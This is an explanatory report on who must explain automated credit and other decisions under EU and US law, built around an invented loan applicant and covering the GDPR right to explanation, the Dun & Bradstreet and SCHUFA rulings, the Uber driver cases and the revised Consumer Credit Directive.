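# Who must explain an AI system's decisions: developers, deployers or outside researchers

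## Who takes part in an automated decision, and what would count as explaining it?

An automated decision is one that software makes about a person, or that an employee makes based on a figure the software produced. Banks use such software to grant or refuse credit, employers to sort job applications, and public offices to settle benefit claims. The software usually relies on a model, a program that has picked up patterns from records of past cases and applies them to new ones. Both the European Union and the United States require someone to explain some of these decisions to the people they affect. But several companies are often involved in a single decision, and each knows only part of how it was made.

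### One refused loan

Ana, an invented applicant, asks her bank for a loan to replace her car. The bank sends her details to a scoring firm, which returns a score of 540. Higher scores mean safer borrowers, and the bank requires at least 575, so it turns her down. One component of the scoring firm's software uses a model licensed from another company to sort the entries in a person's account history into wages, rent, missed payments and so on.

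The staff of the model company know how they trained the model and how it did in their own tests, but they have never heard of Ana. The scoring firm has her file and the formula that produced her score of 540, but it cannot look inside the licensed model and may not know what the bank does with the score. The bank knows its cut-off, any extra rules it applied, and whether a loan officer thought about the case or just accepted the score, but not why the score was 540. Of the four, only Ana knows that she cleared her credit card in March, that her late payments fell in the two months she spent in hospital, and that she is thinking of changing jobs.

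Arrangements like this are common. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, used more than 13,000 public documents to trace links among some 9,700 organisations that supply one another with models, data, computing power and money. They began from 36 large model companies, so their map is densest around those companies and is not a full count of lenders. But they also conclude that responsibility for a system fragments when many organisations produce it together, which fits Ana's case. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives reasons why organisations further down the chain don't learn of a risk. Suppliers keep it to themselves, most likely for commercial confidentiality, or don't realise they have created it. Sometimes the fault lies in how two components interact and appears only once the customer has the system running.

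The person who makes the final decision may not add much to it. In *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) gave the example of a bank employee who uses an AI credit assessment to decide on a loan. Such employees may lack the time or skill to do more than approve the computer's advice, and some follow it to limit their own responsibility. He also pointed out that the bank has probably bought a system in which other people had already made many of the important choices.

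### The roles

A developer builds an AI system or model, and a deployer uses the system to make or support a decision. Here the bank is the deployer, and Ana is the affected person. The company that built the model and the scoring firm that built its own system around it are both developers. The EU's AI Act, whose definitions appear in the European Commission's *Article 3*, uses "provider" for a developer and "downstream provider" for one that integrates a model into its own system, as the scoring firm does.

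Two other parties may examine the system without taking part in the decision. Auditors do so under a contract with the company, often because a law requires it. Outside researchers, who may be academics, journalists or campaigners, have no such contract and choose which systems to investigate. According to *AI auditing* (2024), they typically struggle to get the information a thorough investigation needs. The term "third-party audit" is used for both kinds of work, so readers can't tell from the term alone who paid for an audit. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) reserves it for people with no contractual tie to the developer, but *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) observes that in most third-party audits of algorithms today, the audited company pays the auditor.

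### Two levels and three forms of explanation

A decision-level explanation covers one person's result, such as why Ana scored 540 and why the bank refused her. A system-level explanation covers many people. It might show how often the score misjudges borrowers, or whether women with good records fare worse than men with similar ones. Neither can replace the other. Huang and Grote (2026) point out in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* that a model may perform equally well for every group and still discriminate against one individual, and that it may harm a group without harming each member. They also think it unreasonable to expect ordinary people to judge a model's reliability. Experts have to do this, and the public is entitled to assurance that they have done it properly.

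Figures for Ana's score make it easier to compare the forms a decision-level explanation can take. Suppose four entries in her file count against her, and without them she would score 635. Late payments lower her score by 30 points and recent applications for credit lower it by 25. Neither high card balances nor a short credit history lowers it alone, but together they lower it by 40.

| Entry in Ana's file | Share of the lost points | Score if this entry alone were favourable |
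|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 30 | 570 (refused) |
| Recent applications for credit | 25 | 565 (refused) |
| High card balances | 20 | 580 (approved) |
| Short credit history | 20 | 580 (approved) |

A list of reasons names the main factors behind the refusal, such as "late payments; recent applications for credit". It need not show how much each factor counted, or even in which direction. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) notes that the official reading of the American rule lets a lender write "length of residence" when it means that the residence was too short.

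A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have altered the result, such as "had your card balances been low, we would have approved the loan". Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, define it as a statement that certain variables had certain values, and that the score would have been different if those values had been different and all else had stayed the same; ideally, the change is as small as possible.

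A feature attribution divides the score among the inputs. The middle column of the table does this for Ana's 95 lost points, using Shapley values. Each value averages an entry's effect over every order in which the four entries could switch from favourable to unfavourable, so balances and credit history split their joint 40 points equally.

*Monetizing Explainable AI* (2023), which discusses hiring software, distinguishes counterfactuals, which explain a decision, from attributions, which explain a score. In Ana's case, the scoring firm produced the score and the bank made the decision. The firm can compute the attribution by itself, but it needs the bank's cut-off to work out which change would have got her the loan. The bank has the cut-off but not the formula. It could submit altered versions of her file to see which changes make the score cross 575, if the firm allows that and the bank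 is willing to pay for the queries.

### One text, several purposes

Wachter and her co-authors proposed that an explanation should help people understand a decision, give them grounds to contest it, and show them what to change for next time. Huang and Grote distinguish the last two aims from the question of whether anyone should be using the model at all. Ana may want an explanation for any of four separate practical purposes: to correct an error in her file, to contest a decision that rests on correct data, to do better next time, or to find out whether she was a victim of discrimination.

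Suppose Ana's card balance is wrong because the firm's record dates from before March. With the correct figure, she would score 580 and get her loan. A notice that gives the two largest attributions would list late payments and recent applications. Both of those entries are correct, and she would have no reason to check the card balance. Ana's figures follow an example that Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) constructed in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. They tested it against a procedure that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo had proposed for writing such notices. They do not recommend ranking the entries by the right-hand column instead. If either of two bad entries is enough to trigger a penalty, correcting only one changes nothing, so that ranking would leave both out.

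A counterfactual about card balances would reveal the mistake at once, but Ana would need luck to get one. A longer credit history would also have raised her score to 580, and a program that searches for the smallest change might well return that instead. A copy of the file is better for catching errors than any explanation of the score. Huang and Grote discuss a similar case, a mortgage refusal based on a wrong debt-to-income ratio, and conclude that the lender should confirm with applicants that its record of them is right.

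Now suppose the file is correct and Ana wants to contest the decision. People who pay late may well default more often, but her late payments came from a hospital stay. The two-reason notice that hid the error is fairly useful to her here, because it lists late payments and she has the hospital's letters. In Huang and Grote's account, information makes a decision contestable if it shows a serious possibility of error, which is enough to start a review but not necessarily to win one. Ana meets that standard, but she cannot learn from the notice that a review that disregarded the late payments would leave her at 570, five points short.

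An applicant who wants to do better next time needs an explanation that identifies a change she can make. She can pay down her card balances, but she can lengthen her credit history only by waiting. Even a change she can make may not help if the explanation omits what else must stay the same. Barocas and colleagues describe an applicant who learns that a higher income would help and takes a better-paid job, but in doing so shortens his length of employment, which the model also uses. To tailor its advice to people's plans, a lender would have to find out much more about their lives, which few applicants would welcome.

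Testing for discrimination requires another counterfactual, one that changes Ana's sex and keeps everything else the same. It is useless as advice, so a program that looks for easy changes will tend to leave it out. Barocas and colleagues warn that such a program can hide the fact that a decision depended on race and leave people believing that they controlled the outcome. A single comparison can also miss discrimination. Huang and Grote imagine a model in which being white or being a man would not have helped a rejected job applicant, but being a white man would have. With *n* such yes-or-no characteristics, there are 2ⁿ − 1 combinations to test, so five characteristics require 31 checks. These checks may still miss a model's reliance on a stand-in such as a postcode, which stays the same when the tester changes the applicant's sex or race.

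### Four tests

An explanation should first of all be accurate. Researchers call this faithfulness, which Shanklin and colleagues define as the extent to which an explanation accurately represents the model's behaviour for a particular input. Explanations can become less faithful when a system is built by a chain of companies. In *AI Supply Chains*, Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025) studied firms that cannot probe their suppliers' models and so combine the suppliers' explanations with their own. They proved that the error can grow exponentially with the length of the chain. In their simulations, the combined explanation also pointed in a different direction from one computed with access to the whole system, and a person who followed it had to change more to reverse the result. The simulations used small networks and synthetic data, so the size of the effect in real lending is unknown.

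An explanation should also be specific to the case. If the bank writes boilerplate, such as that Ana "did not meet our lending criteria", the sentence is accurate but would fit every other applicant refused that day.

Whether the recipient can act on an explanation depends on who is reading it and for what purpose, as Ana's notice shows. It also depends on time, since advice about the next application holds only while the model and the cut-off stay roughly the same.

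The last question is whether anyone can check the explanation. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue that a bank and a refused applicant have opposing interests, and that one decision usually has many possible explanations. The bank can pick the one that suits it, and an outsider will not be able to tell. Huang and Grote would let applicants ask the model a limited number of their own "what if" questions with a case worker's help, though they concede that this costs money and could expose private data. Bordt and colleagues treat a system's developer and user as one party because, they say, their interests typically align. But Ana's bank may be unable to check the reasons the scoring firm sends it, which puts it in a weaker position than they assume.

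Lawmakers have taken three approaches. European Union law gives the affected person a right to an explanation, and under the AI Act she claims it from the deployer (European Commission, *Article 86*). American law requires a lender that refuses credit to send an adverse action notice stating its principal reasons. Other laws apply to the system as a whole and require companies to commission bias audits, which test whether results differ between groups, or to give outside researchers access.

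## Does EU data protection law give people a right to an explanation?

EU data protection law gives people affected by a decision the right to an explanation if software alone made the decision and they ask for one. The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, settled this in February 2025 in a dispute over an Austrian phone contract. It was interpreting the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU adopted in 2016 and which has applied since May 2018. Before the ruling, lawyers disagreed about whether the right existed, mainly because the GDPR mentions an explanation only in its preamble.

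### The text

Article 22 covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A person has the right not to be subject to such a decision unless it is necessary for a contract, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. A company that relies on a contract or consent must offer safeguards that, at a minimum, let the person give their point of view, contest the decision and have a human step in.

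Articles 13, 14 and 15 require the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use someone's personal data, to give that person information.

| Passage | When it applies | What the controller owes |
|---|---|---|
| Articles 13(2)(f) and 14(2)(g) | When the controller obtains the data, from the person (13) or from elsewhere (14) | "Meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions, their significance and their "envisaged consequences" |
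| Article 15(1)(h) | When the person asks | The same, in the same words |
| Article 22(3) | When software alone decides, under a contract or with consent | Human intervention, a chance to give one's view, a chance to contest the decision |
| Recital 71 (preamble, not binding) | When software alone decides | The safeguards of Article 22(3), plus "an explanation of the decision reached" |

### The dispute among scholars

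Goodman and Flaxman (2016) brought the idea of a right to explanation to computer scientists in *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"*. They pointed to the "meaningful information" in Articles 13 and 14 and asked what it would take to supply it. They argued that people can explain an algorithm's decision only if they can put the trained model into words and understand it. An adequate explanation, they thought, would at least show how the inputs relate to the predictions, so that a reader could tell which features matter most, or whether a minority applicant is less likely to get a loan. Such an explanation describes the system as a whole, but they also wrote in their summary that users could ask for an explanation of a decision about themselves, and this was the claim that spread. Companies had reason to care whether it was true, because fines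 could reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017) replied with *Why a right to explanation of automated decision-making does not exist*. They distinguished explanations of a system from explanations of a specific decision, and explanations given before a decision from those given after it. Before a decision, a controller can only describe the system, since there is no result yet to explain. The public had in mind an explanation, after the fact, of a specific decision about a person. Wachter and colleagues searched the GDPR for a legal basis for this kind of explanation.

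They pointed first to the safeguards in Article 22, which do not include an explanation. Recital 71 does include one, but recitals are not binding. The Court of Justice had held in 1989 that a recital can help to interpret a rule but cannot be a rule itself. They also thought that lawmakers had left the explanation out of the article on purpose. In 2013 the European Parliament wanted to put it in the binding article. The Council, where the member states' governments sit, wanted it only in a recital, and the final text followed the Council. They argued that fining companies for breaching a duty that nobody had clearly set out would conflict with the rule of law.

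That left the articles on information. Articles 13 and 14 require controllers to give notice at about the time they obtain the data, which is before the decision, so the notice can only be general. Article 15 was harder to dismiss, because a person can ask for the information at any time, including after a decision against them. Wachter and colleagues relied on the word "envisaged". A controller can describe the envisaged consequences of a system, but the word makes little sense for a decision already taken. They concluded that Article 15 also covers only the general workings of the system, because all three articles use the same words. They called this a "right to be informed".

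"Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the ..." makes a strong case that Article 22 contains no such right, and the drafting history supports it. The paper's argument about Article 15 is weaker because it depends on the word "envisaged", which describes the consequences of the processing. The duty to give information about "the logic involved" is a separate part of the same sentence.

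Selbst and Powles (2017), in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation*, built their reply on that duty. They criticised Goodman and Flaxman for first basing the right on Recital 71, then moving it to Articles 13 and 14, and never explaining how it would work. But they thought the rebuttal by Wachter and colleagues did more harm, because Wachter and colleagues had found a right to an explanation of how systems work, yet chose a title that denied any right to explanation. Selbst and Powles expected that the first company sued under these articles would cite that title in its defence.

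They argued from the word "meaningful" that the information must make sense to someone without technical training, because the controller owes it to the person concerned. It must also be useful, and at a minimum should let people exercise their other rights, such as the right to contest the decision. They found support in other language versions of the GDPR, which have equal force. The French version uses the term "useful information", and the German word suggests that the information should be telling. However, they did not want a fixed format. They thought that requiring controllers always to name the principal factors, which is close to what American law requires of lenders, might keep companies from using complex models that they could usefully explain in some other way.

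Selbst and Powles also doubted that the system could be separated so neatly from the decision. Most trained models are deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always give the same output, so anyone with a complete account of the model and a person's data can work out that person's result. This does not quite settle the matter, because neither side believed that the GDPR requires a complete account. But Wachter and colleagues still need an example of meaningful information about the system that doesn't help explain an individual decision.

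The case of Ana, who was refused a loan with a score of 540, shows how hard that is. Her bank could tell her that the software uses late payments, recent applications, card balances and length of credit history. She could check those four entries in her file, but she would not know why she had scored 540. If the scoring firm also told her how much each entry counts, she would have most of an explanation of her score.

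Two other papers addressed the question before the courts did. In *The Right to Explanation, Explained* (2019), Kaminski agreed that the GDPR includes a right to an explanation, but thought the dispute had drawn attention away from the wider set of accountability rules that the right is part of. Edwards and Veale were more sceptical in *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018). They called the provisions a "strange mishmash" that did not clearly create such a right, and warned that countries might interpret them differently.

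### A good score and a refusal

The Court of Justice of the EU decided the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused to sign or extend a €10-a-month contract with a customer known as CK because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a scoring firm, rated her as not creditworthy enough. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the firm to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The firm went to court, arguing that a trade secret entitled it to disclose nothing beyond what she already had.

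CK already had a score and a statement that the firm had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". The score indicated very good credit standing, yet the operator had refused her a contract for €10 a month. In October 2019 a federal court ruled that the firm had breached Article 15(1)(h), because CK could not tell from this information how the firm had arrived at its forecast of her behaviour. The ruling became final, but when she asked the City of Vienna, the enforcing authority, to carry it out, the city refused, saying the firm had done enough, although the firm had told her nothing new since the ruling.

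CK sued again. The Administrative Court in Vienna now had to determine exactly what the firm must hand over, and it appointed an expert, who drew up a minimum list:

- the personal data that the firm had used for each factor, such as CK's date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula behind the score;
- the value that the firm had assigned to CK for each factor;
- the intervals within which the firm gives different data the same value.

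So that CK could check all this, the expert also called for a list of the scores the firm had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and the six months after hers. The Vienna court suspected that the firm's account was untrue and thought only disclosure on this scale would allow anyone to verify it. But the check might require disclosing other people's personal data, and the firm still claimed a trade secret. In February 2022 the court referred its questions to the Court of Justice, which answered three years later.

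### What the explanation must contain

The judges reasoned that Article 15(1)(h) exists mainly so that people can use their rights under Article 22, and that nobody can properly contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it. In paragraph 57 they cited Recital 71 and held that Article 15(1)(h) gives the affected person "a genuine right to an explanation" of both how the mechanism worked and the result it produced.

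The recital remains non-binding. The judges used it to interpret an article, which Wachter and colleagues had accepted as its proper role. But the judges found the right in Article 15, as Selbst and Powles had urged. Like Selbst and Powles, they compared the language versions and concluded that the different senses of "meaningful" complement one another. They also rejected the argument from timing, because the controller must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to someone's data to obtain a specific result, and it can do that only once there is a result.

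The judges ruled that a controller cannot meet the duty by just sending a complex formula or by describing every step of the process in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The second item on the expert's list would therefore not have counted as an explanation on its own. A controller also cannot argue that its system is too complicated to explain. According to paragraph 61, the affected person must be able to understand which of their data the controller used. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds "and how they have been used". The release has no legal force, but the addition fits the rest of the reasoning, since a list of data alone would not explain a result.

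The judges came closest to practical advice in paragraph 62, where they wrote that the Vienna court could find it sufficient for the firm to tell CK how far different data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, although they did not use the term. They offered it as one acceptable form among others and did not say which changes a controller must mention. Ana's scoring firm could therefore choose to tell her how a longer credit history would have changed her result, which would not help her spot an outdated card balance.

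For errors of that kind, the judges pointed to another part of Article 15, the right to see one's own data and check that they are correct. Ana would be wise to use both rights, because she could find the outdated balance in the copy of her file and learn from the explanation whether it affected the decision.

The judges dealt separately with CK's puzzling score. If the firm sent the operator a different profile from the one it showed her, she is entitled to see the operator's version. The firm must also explain how it arrived at the real result, including why that result differs from the one it had attributed to "equal weighting". An explanation that sounds plausible but describes some other calculation therefore breaches the GDPR. Researchers would call this a faithfulness requirement, and the judges stated it more plainly than Article 15 or the recital does.

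### Trade secrets, and who checks the explanation

A controller that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or someone else's personal data may no longer decide for itself what to hold back. It must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests on each side and decides whether the affected person may see all of it or only part. Secrecy should not lead to a refusal of all information. An Austrian law generally ruled out access where it would compromise a business or trade secret. The judges held that this law conflicts with the GDPR, because the interests must be weighed case by case and a member state cannot fix the outcome in advance.

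This protects people better against a blanket refusal than against a false explanation. The Vienna court had asked whether information is "meaningful" only if CK can check whether it is true, and warned that otherwise any controller could supply incorrect information. The judges required a true explanation but did not give her the means to test it. They did not order the list of other scores that the expert wanted. They also described the authority's or court's task as balancing interests, and did not say that it must compare the explanation with the model.

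An authority could do so, because Article 58 lets it demand all the information it needs from a controller, and the authority's staff are bound to secrecy. But it needs a reason to look, and most people who receive a smooth but inaccurate explanation won't know they have grounds to complain. CK had an unusual advantage because her good score visibly contradicted the refusal, and even then the court in Vienna needed an outside expert. Bordt and colleagues worry that a company can choose the explanation that suits it best from several possible ones, and this concern applies to Article 15 as much as to any other rule.

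After the ruling in her favour, CK also waited more than five years for the judgment from Luxembourg, which the local court in Vienna then had to apply.

### Only when software decides alone

The right also has a narrow scope. The judges ruled on decisions within Article 22, which rest solely on automated processing, and left open whether a person has the same right when a human took part. In the two-stage process common in lending, whether the ruling applies therefore depends largely on what the human did. Data protection authorities issued joint guidelines in 2017 under which a token human review does not take a decision outside Article 22. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the available data.

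The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this test in April 2023, in three cases that drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had notified some of its drivers that it had deactivated their accounts for fraud, and they lost significant income as a result, according to the summary of one of the cases in WageIndicator's *April 2023*. Uber replied that its staff had reviewed the decisions. The lower court had accepted this, but the appeal judges found the reviews to be little more than "a purely symbolic act", according to Fountain Court Chambers, a set of London barristers, one of whom assisted the drivers. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre lists the decisions that met the legal test, which included assigning rides, calculating prices, rating drivers, computing fraud scores and deactivating accounts.

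The legal scholar Metikoš (2023) analysed the rulings in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* ("Explain it to me one more time"). The judges ordered the companies to disclose the factors behind a decision and their weighting "at an aggregated level", in enough detail for the driver to understand the reasons. They rejected the trade secret defence because the companies could protect their secrets by withholding only part of the information. The appeal court thus read Article 15 as requiring something close to an explanation of the decision two years before the Court of Justice did, though it turned down one driver's request.

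Metikoš mainly criticises the Amsterdam judges for holding that Article 15(1)(h) applies only to decisions that software makes alone. The article requires information "at least in those cases", which could equally set a minimum and leave room for other cases. The Austrian authority had read it more broadly in 2020, when it granted a request about a decision that was not fully automated. Countries had diverged, as Edwards and Veale predicted, and the disagreement remains because the Court of Justice answered only for Article 22 decisions.

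Ana can demand an explanation if a loan officer merely accepted her score of 540. But if the officer spent ten minutes on her file and then followed the score, a Dutch court might well say that she cannot, even though the score contributed just as much to her rejection. She has no way of knowing which happened. The rule also gives banks that don't want to explain their decisions a reason to add a human reviewer. The Court's SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 and Article 86 of the AI Act narrow this gap. Under SCHUFA, the score itself can count as the decision, and Article 86 covers some decisions in which a human took part.

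Ana must also know that she can ask. She should receive the notices under Articles 13 and 14 without asking, but they come early, usually as part of a privacy policy, and describe the system in general terms. American lenders must include their reasons with a refusal, but the GDPR does not require a bank to include an explanation with its own.

### Enforcement since the rulings

The Amsterdam drivers did not get their information immediately after winning in court. In October 2023, in a case concerning two drivers, the court found that Uber had failed to comply and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

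In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority imposed a far larger sum, fining Uber €824.99 million. The French authority, CNIL, worked with the Dutch on the case and describes the decision in *Automated decisions* (2026). The case began with a complaint that a French human rights group filed in 2020 on behalf of more than 170 drivers. Uber's software had suspended drivers for suspected fraud and suspended or permanently removed others for low customer ratings, with no human intervention at any stage. Sterling (2026), in the Reuters story *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, reported that the authority also faulted Uber for not informing drivers adequately, and that only one GDPR fine has been larger. Uber said that it would appeal and that its policies include human reviews.

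The fine shows that breaching Article 22 can be expensive. It gives less guidance on what a good explanation looks like, because CNIL attributes the breach to the absence of human involvement and does not mention the Dun & Bradstreet judgment. In a 2026 collective claim, the foundation WIE International alleges that Uber also breaches Article 22 when its software sets drivers' pay and allocates rides.

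### Proposals to change Article 22

The United Kingdom kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. A 2025 law replaced its Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D (EdLaw, *Automated individual decision-making*).

The EU may amend its version too. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to rewrite Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. The proposal would have replaced the right not to be subject to automated decisions with rules on when companies may let software decide. A company could have relied on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision. This would have made it easier to automate decisions, so people could probably have asked for an explanation in more cases, but they would have had a weaker right to avoid such decisions.

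Governments have so far shown little enthusiasm for the change to Article 22. In February 2026 the presidency of the Council of the EU circulated a compromise, the *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026). EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, reported in *The Digital Omnibus* that the change had disappeared from a draft of the first compromise. This was a negotiating position, and the Council still has to agree on a final text with the Parliament. In April the Council was discussing a second compromise. According to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), negotiators reached a provisional deal on the AI half of the package in May, but by June the half that contains the GDPR amendments was lagging well behind.

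## When one firm computes the score and another acts on it, which must explain?

When a bank acts on a score from another firm, the applicant may get an explanation from neither. The bank can say that the score decided the matter, and the scoring firm can reply that it only supplied a number. *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* (Hubrig, 2026) calls this "organised irresponsibility". EU law now places duties on both firms. A 2023 judgment requires the scoring firm to explain its score if the recipient relies heavily on it, and credit rules that took effect in November 2026 require a lender to explain an automated credit assessment to any consumer who asks.

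### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA is a private German scoring firm. It holds data on about 68 million people, almost the entire adult population, according to *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by the consumer federation vzbv. SCHUFA predicts whether a person will pay based on the past behaviour of people with similar characteristics.

A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA had sent the lender negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but treated the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions. Hesse's data protection commissioner rejected her complaint, and she went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden.

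The Wiesbaden judges saw that the applicant might be unable to get an explanation from either company. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not owe her an explanation. The bank might owe her one but could not give it, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The judges therefore asked the Court of Justice whether producing a score could itself be a decision.

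The Court of Justice held in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, that calculating a credit score can itself be a decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. The regulation does not define "decision", and the judges read the word broadly. Article 22 applies only to automated decisions, and SCHUFA's software produced the score automatically. The decision must also have significant effects, and the judges held that a score does if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. The score met this test because the Wiesbaden court had found that banks refuse the loan in almost all cases where the score is too low.

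The judges also agreed with the Wiesbaden court that treating the score as only a preparatory step would leave a gap, because companies could get round Article 22 by dividing the work between them. Article 22 can therefore still apply when a loan officer at the bank signs the refusal, but only if software alone produced the score.

The ruling threatened SCHUFA's business as well as its secrecy. Producing such scores was now unlawful unless one of the exceptions in Article 22 applied. The Wiesbaden court found only one German provision that might authorise the scores and doubted that it was valid, partly because it regulated the use of scores and not their production. Scoring firms therefore had good reason to argue that lenders do not draw strongly on their scores.

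### What follows for Ana's loan

Ana's bank turns down anyone who scores below 575, so it draws strongly on her score of 540. The scoring firm must therefore explain the score, as the firm in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* had to after a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract. But the scoring firm may not know the bank's cut-off or other rules, so it may be unable to say which change would have got Ana the loan.

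Under the judgment, the bank must still explain its own automated decisions. If its software refuses Ana automatically, the refusal is a second automated decision, and the bank owes her an explanation of it. More of the duty falls on the bank if the score is only one of several factors. Suppose the bank's program combines Ana's score of 540 with her income and time in her job, and often approves people with low scores. The bank's program then makes the decision, and the bank must explain a result based partly on a number it cannot break down. If a loan officer weighs the whole file and regularly departs from the score, there may be no automated decision.

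| How the bank decides | Who owes Ana an explanation under the GDPR | Who owes it under the Consumer Credit Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Software refuses everyone below 575 | The scoring firm for the score, the bank for the refusal | The bank |
| An officer signs, but nearly always follows the score | The scoring firm; the bank too if the review is a formality | The bank |
| The bank's software weighs the score with other data | The bank; probably not the scoring firm | The bank |
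| An officer weighs the file and often departs from the score | Possibly nobody | The bank |

### How to prove that a lender draws strongly on a score

The Court of Justice relied on the finding about "almost all cases" but set no minimum percentage. In a position paper, vzbv complained that nobody had yet defined in general terms when a score's influence is decisive. Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), asks whether the score decisively guided the recipient's action, which rewords the test but doesn't make it easier to apply.

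Because the bank holds the evidence, applicants have trouble proving that it relied on a score. German courts have responded with presumptions. In *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (April 2025), the regional court LG Bayreuth presumed that a company that pays for scores relies decisively on them unless proven otherwise. On 21 October 2026 the Bundesgerichtshof, Germany's highest civil court, adopted a presumption based on timing, which Hubrig calls the "lightning and thunder rule". If a refusal comes shortly after SCHUFA sends a score, the court presumes that the score caused the refusal.

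In October 2023, SCHUFA sent one of the claimants a letter listing every score it had given companies in the previous twelve months. Pfitzer (2026) reports in *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* that the scores sent to a single bank put the probability that he would meet his obligations at anywhere from 2.13% to 22.43%, and that the letter did not explain the difference. A court in Dresden had ordered SCHUFA to disclose, among other things, how it weighted its criteria. Germany's Federal Court of Justice overturned the Dresden rulings, and the Dresden court must now rehear four cases, according to ntv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026).

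Hubrig objects to another part of the judgment, which lets people demand a detailed explanation of the calculation only after they have suffered a concrete disadvantage, such as a refused loan. They therefore cannot examine the formula before it harms them. That is a loss, but the limit follows from the SCHUFA judgment, in which a score becomes a decision only because somebody acts on it. People who have not yet applied for anything can still ask for a copy of their data.

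Timing is also weak evidence. A bank that checks every applicant's score will have received one shortly before every refusal, including those it bases on low income. A more reliable test would be for the bank to rerun Ana's application with a score of 580 and everything else unchanged. If the bank then approved the loan, the score was decisive. The scoring firm, which now has to rebut the presumption, would need the bank's help to run this test.

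Companies might try to avoid the duty to explain by changing their contracts or procedures. A scoring firm could forbid its customers to rely on the score alone, but this would achieve little if they still refused nearly everyone with a low score, because the Court of Justice looked at what banks actually do. Adding a loan officer who follows the score would not help either. Adding other data might help if the bank gave them enough weight to approve many people with low scores. The scoring firm would then probably not have to explain the decision, and if the bank also gave its loan officers real discretion, the GDPR might not require an explanation from either company.

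Germany has since given scoring firms less reason to try. A new section 37a of its data protection act, in force since 20 November 2026, creates an exception to the prohibition in Article 22 but limits which data a score may use. Bitkom (2026), an industry association, objected that the draft banned address data without exception. A firm whose scores are not decisive falls outside section 37a, but the German data protection authorities state in the Datenschutzkonferenz's *Anwendungsbereich des neuen § 37a BDSG bei Scoring-Sachverhalten* (2026) that it still needs a legal basis for scoring. If it relies on its own legitimate interests, they add, it should consider the reasons behind section 37a's data limits.

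### The lender's duty under credit law

The revised Consumer Credit Directive, *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), places the duty on the creditor. Article 18(8) applies whenever a credit assessment "involves" automated processing of personal data, a much lower threshold than the GDPR's "based solely". The consumer can ask the creditor for:

- a "clear and comprehensible explanation" of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its significance and effects on the decision;
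- a chance to give their own point of view;
- a review of the assessment and of the decision.

Ana can therefore ask her bank for an explanation even if an officer spent ten minutes on her file. Because the explanation must cover the "effects on the decision", telling her the score probably wouldn't be enough. The bank would also have to explain how the score affected her application, which seems to include telling her the cut-off.

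She still has to ask for the reasons, because Article 18(9) requires the bank only to inform her of the refusal without delay, not to explain it. If automated processing played a part, the bank must also tell her so and inform her of her right to a human assessment and how to contest the decision.

The directive puts the duty to explain on the lender, which the Court of Justice thought unable to fulfil it. A bank generally does not know the logic behind a score it has bought, and Article 18 does not oblige the scoring firm to supply it, so the bank would have to secure this information in its contract. Article 18(11) also forbids lenders to base an assessment exclusively on credit history. This may weaken the scoring firm's own duty, which depends on lenders drawing strongly on the score. The more weight they give to income and expenses, the harder that is to show.

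For credit scoring, Article 18(8) of the directive probably also replaces the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act. Górski (2026) points out in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* that Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right. But the directive covers only credit, so people turned down by a landlord or phone company because of a score may still depend on the GDPR for an explanation.

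Member states had to write the directive into national law by 20 November 2025 and apply it from 20 November 2026 (Austrian Parliament). Germany's parliament passed the necessary act late, on 17 April 2026, and added the new scoring rules to it, according to Noerr's *Act implementing the Consumer Credit Directive 2023 passed* (2026). In Austria, a bill for a new Consumer Credit Act provides for fines for every breach of the directive's obligations (Austrian Parliament). Courts have had almost no time to interpret any of these rules.

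### SCHUFA's new score

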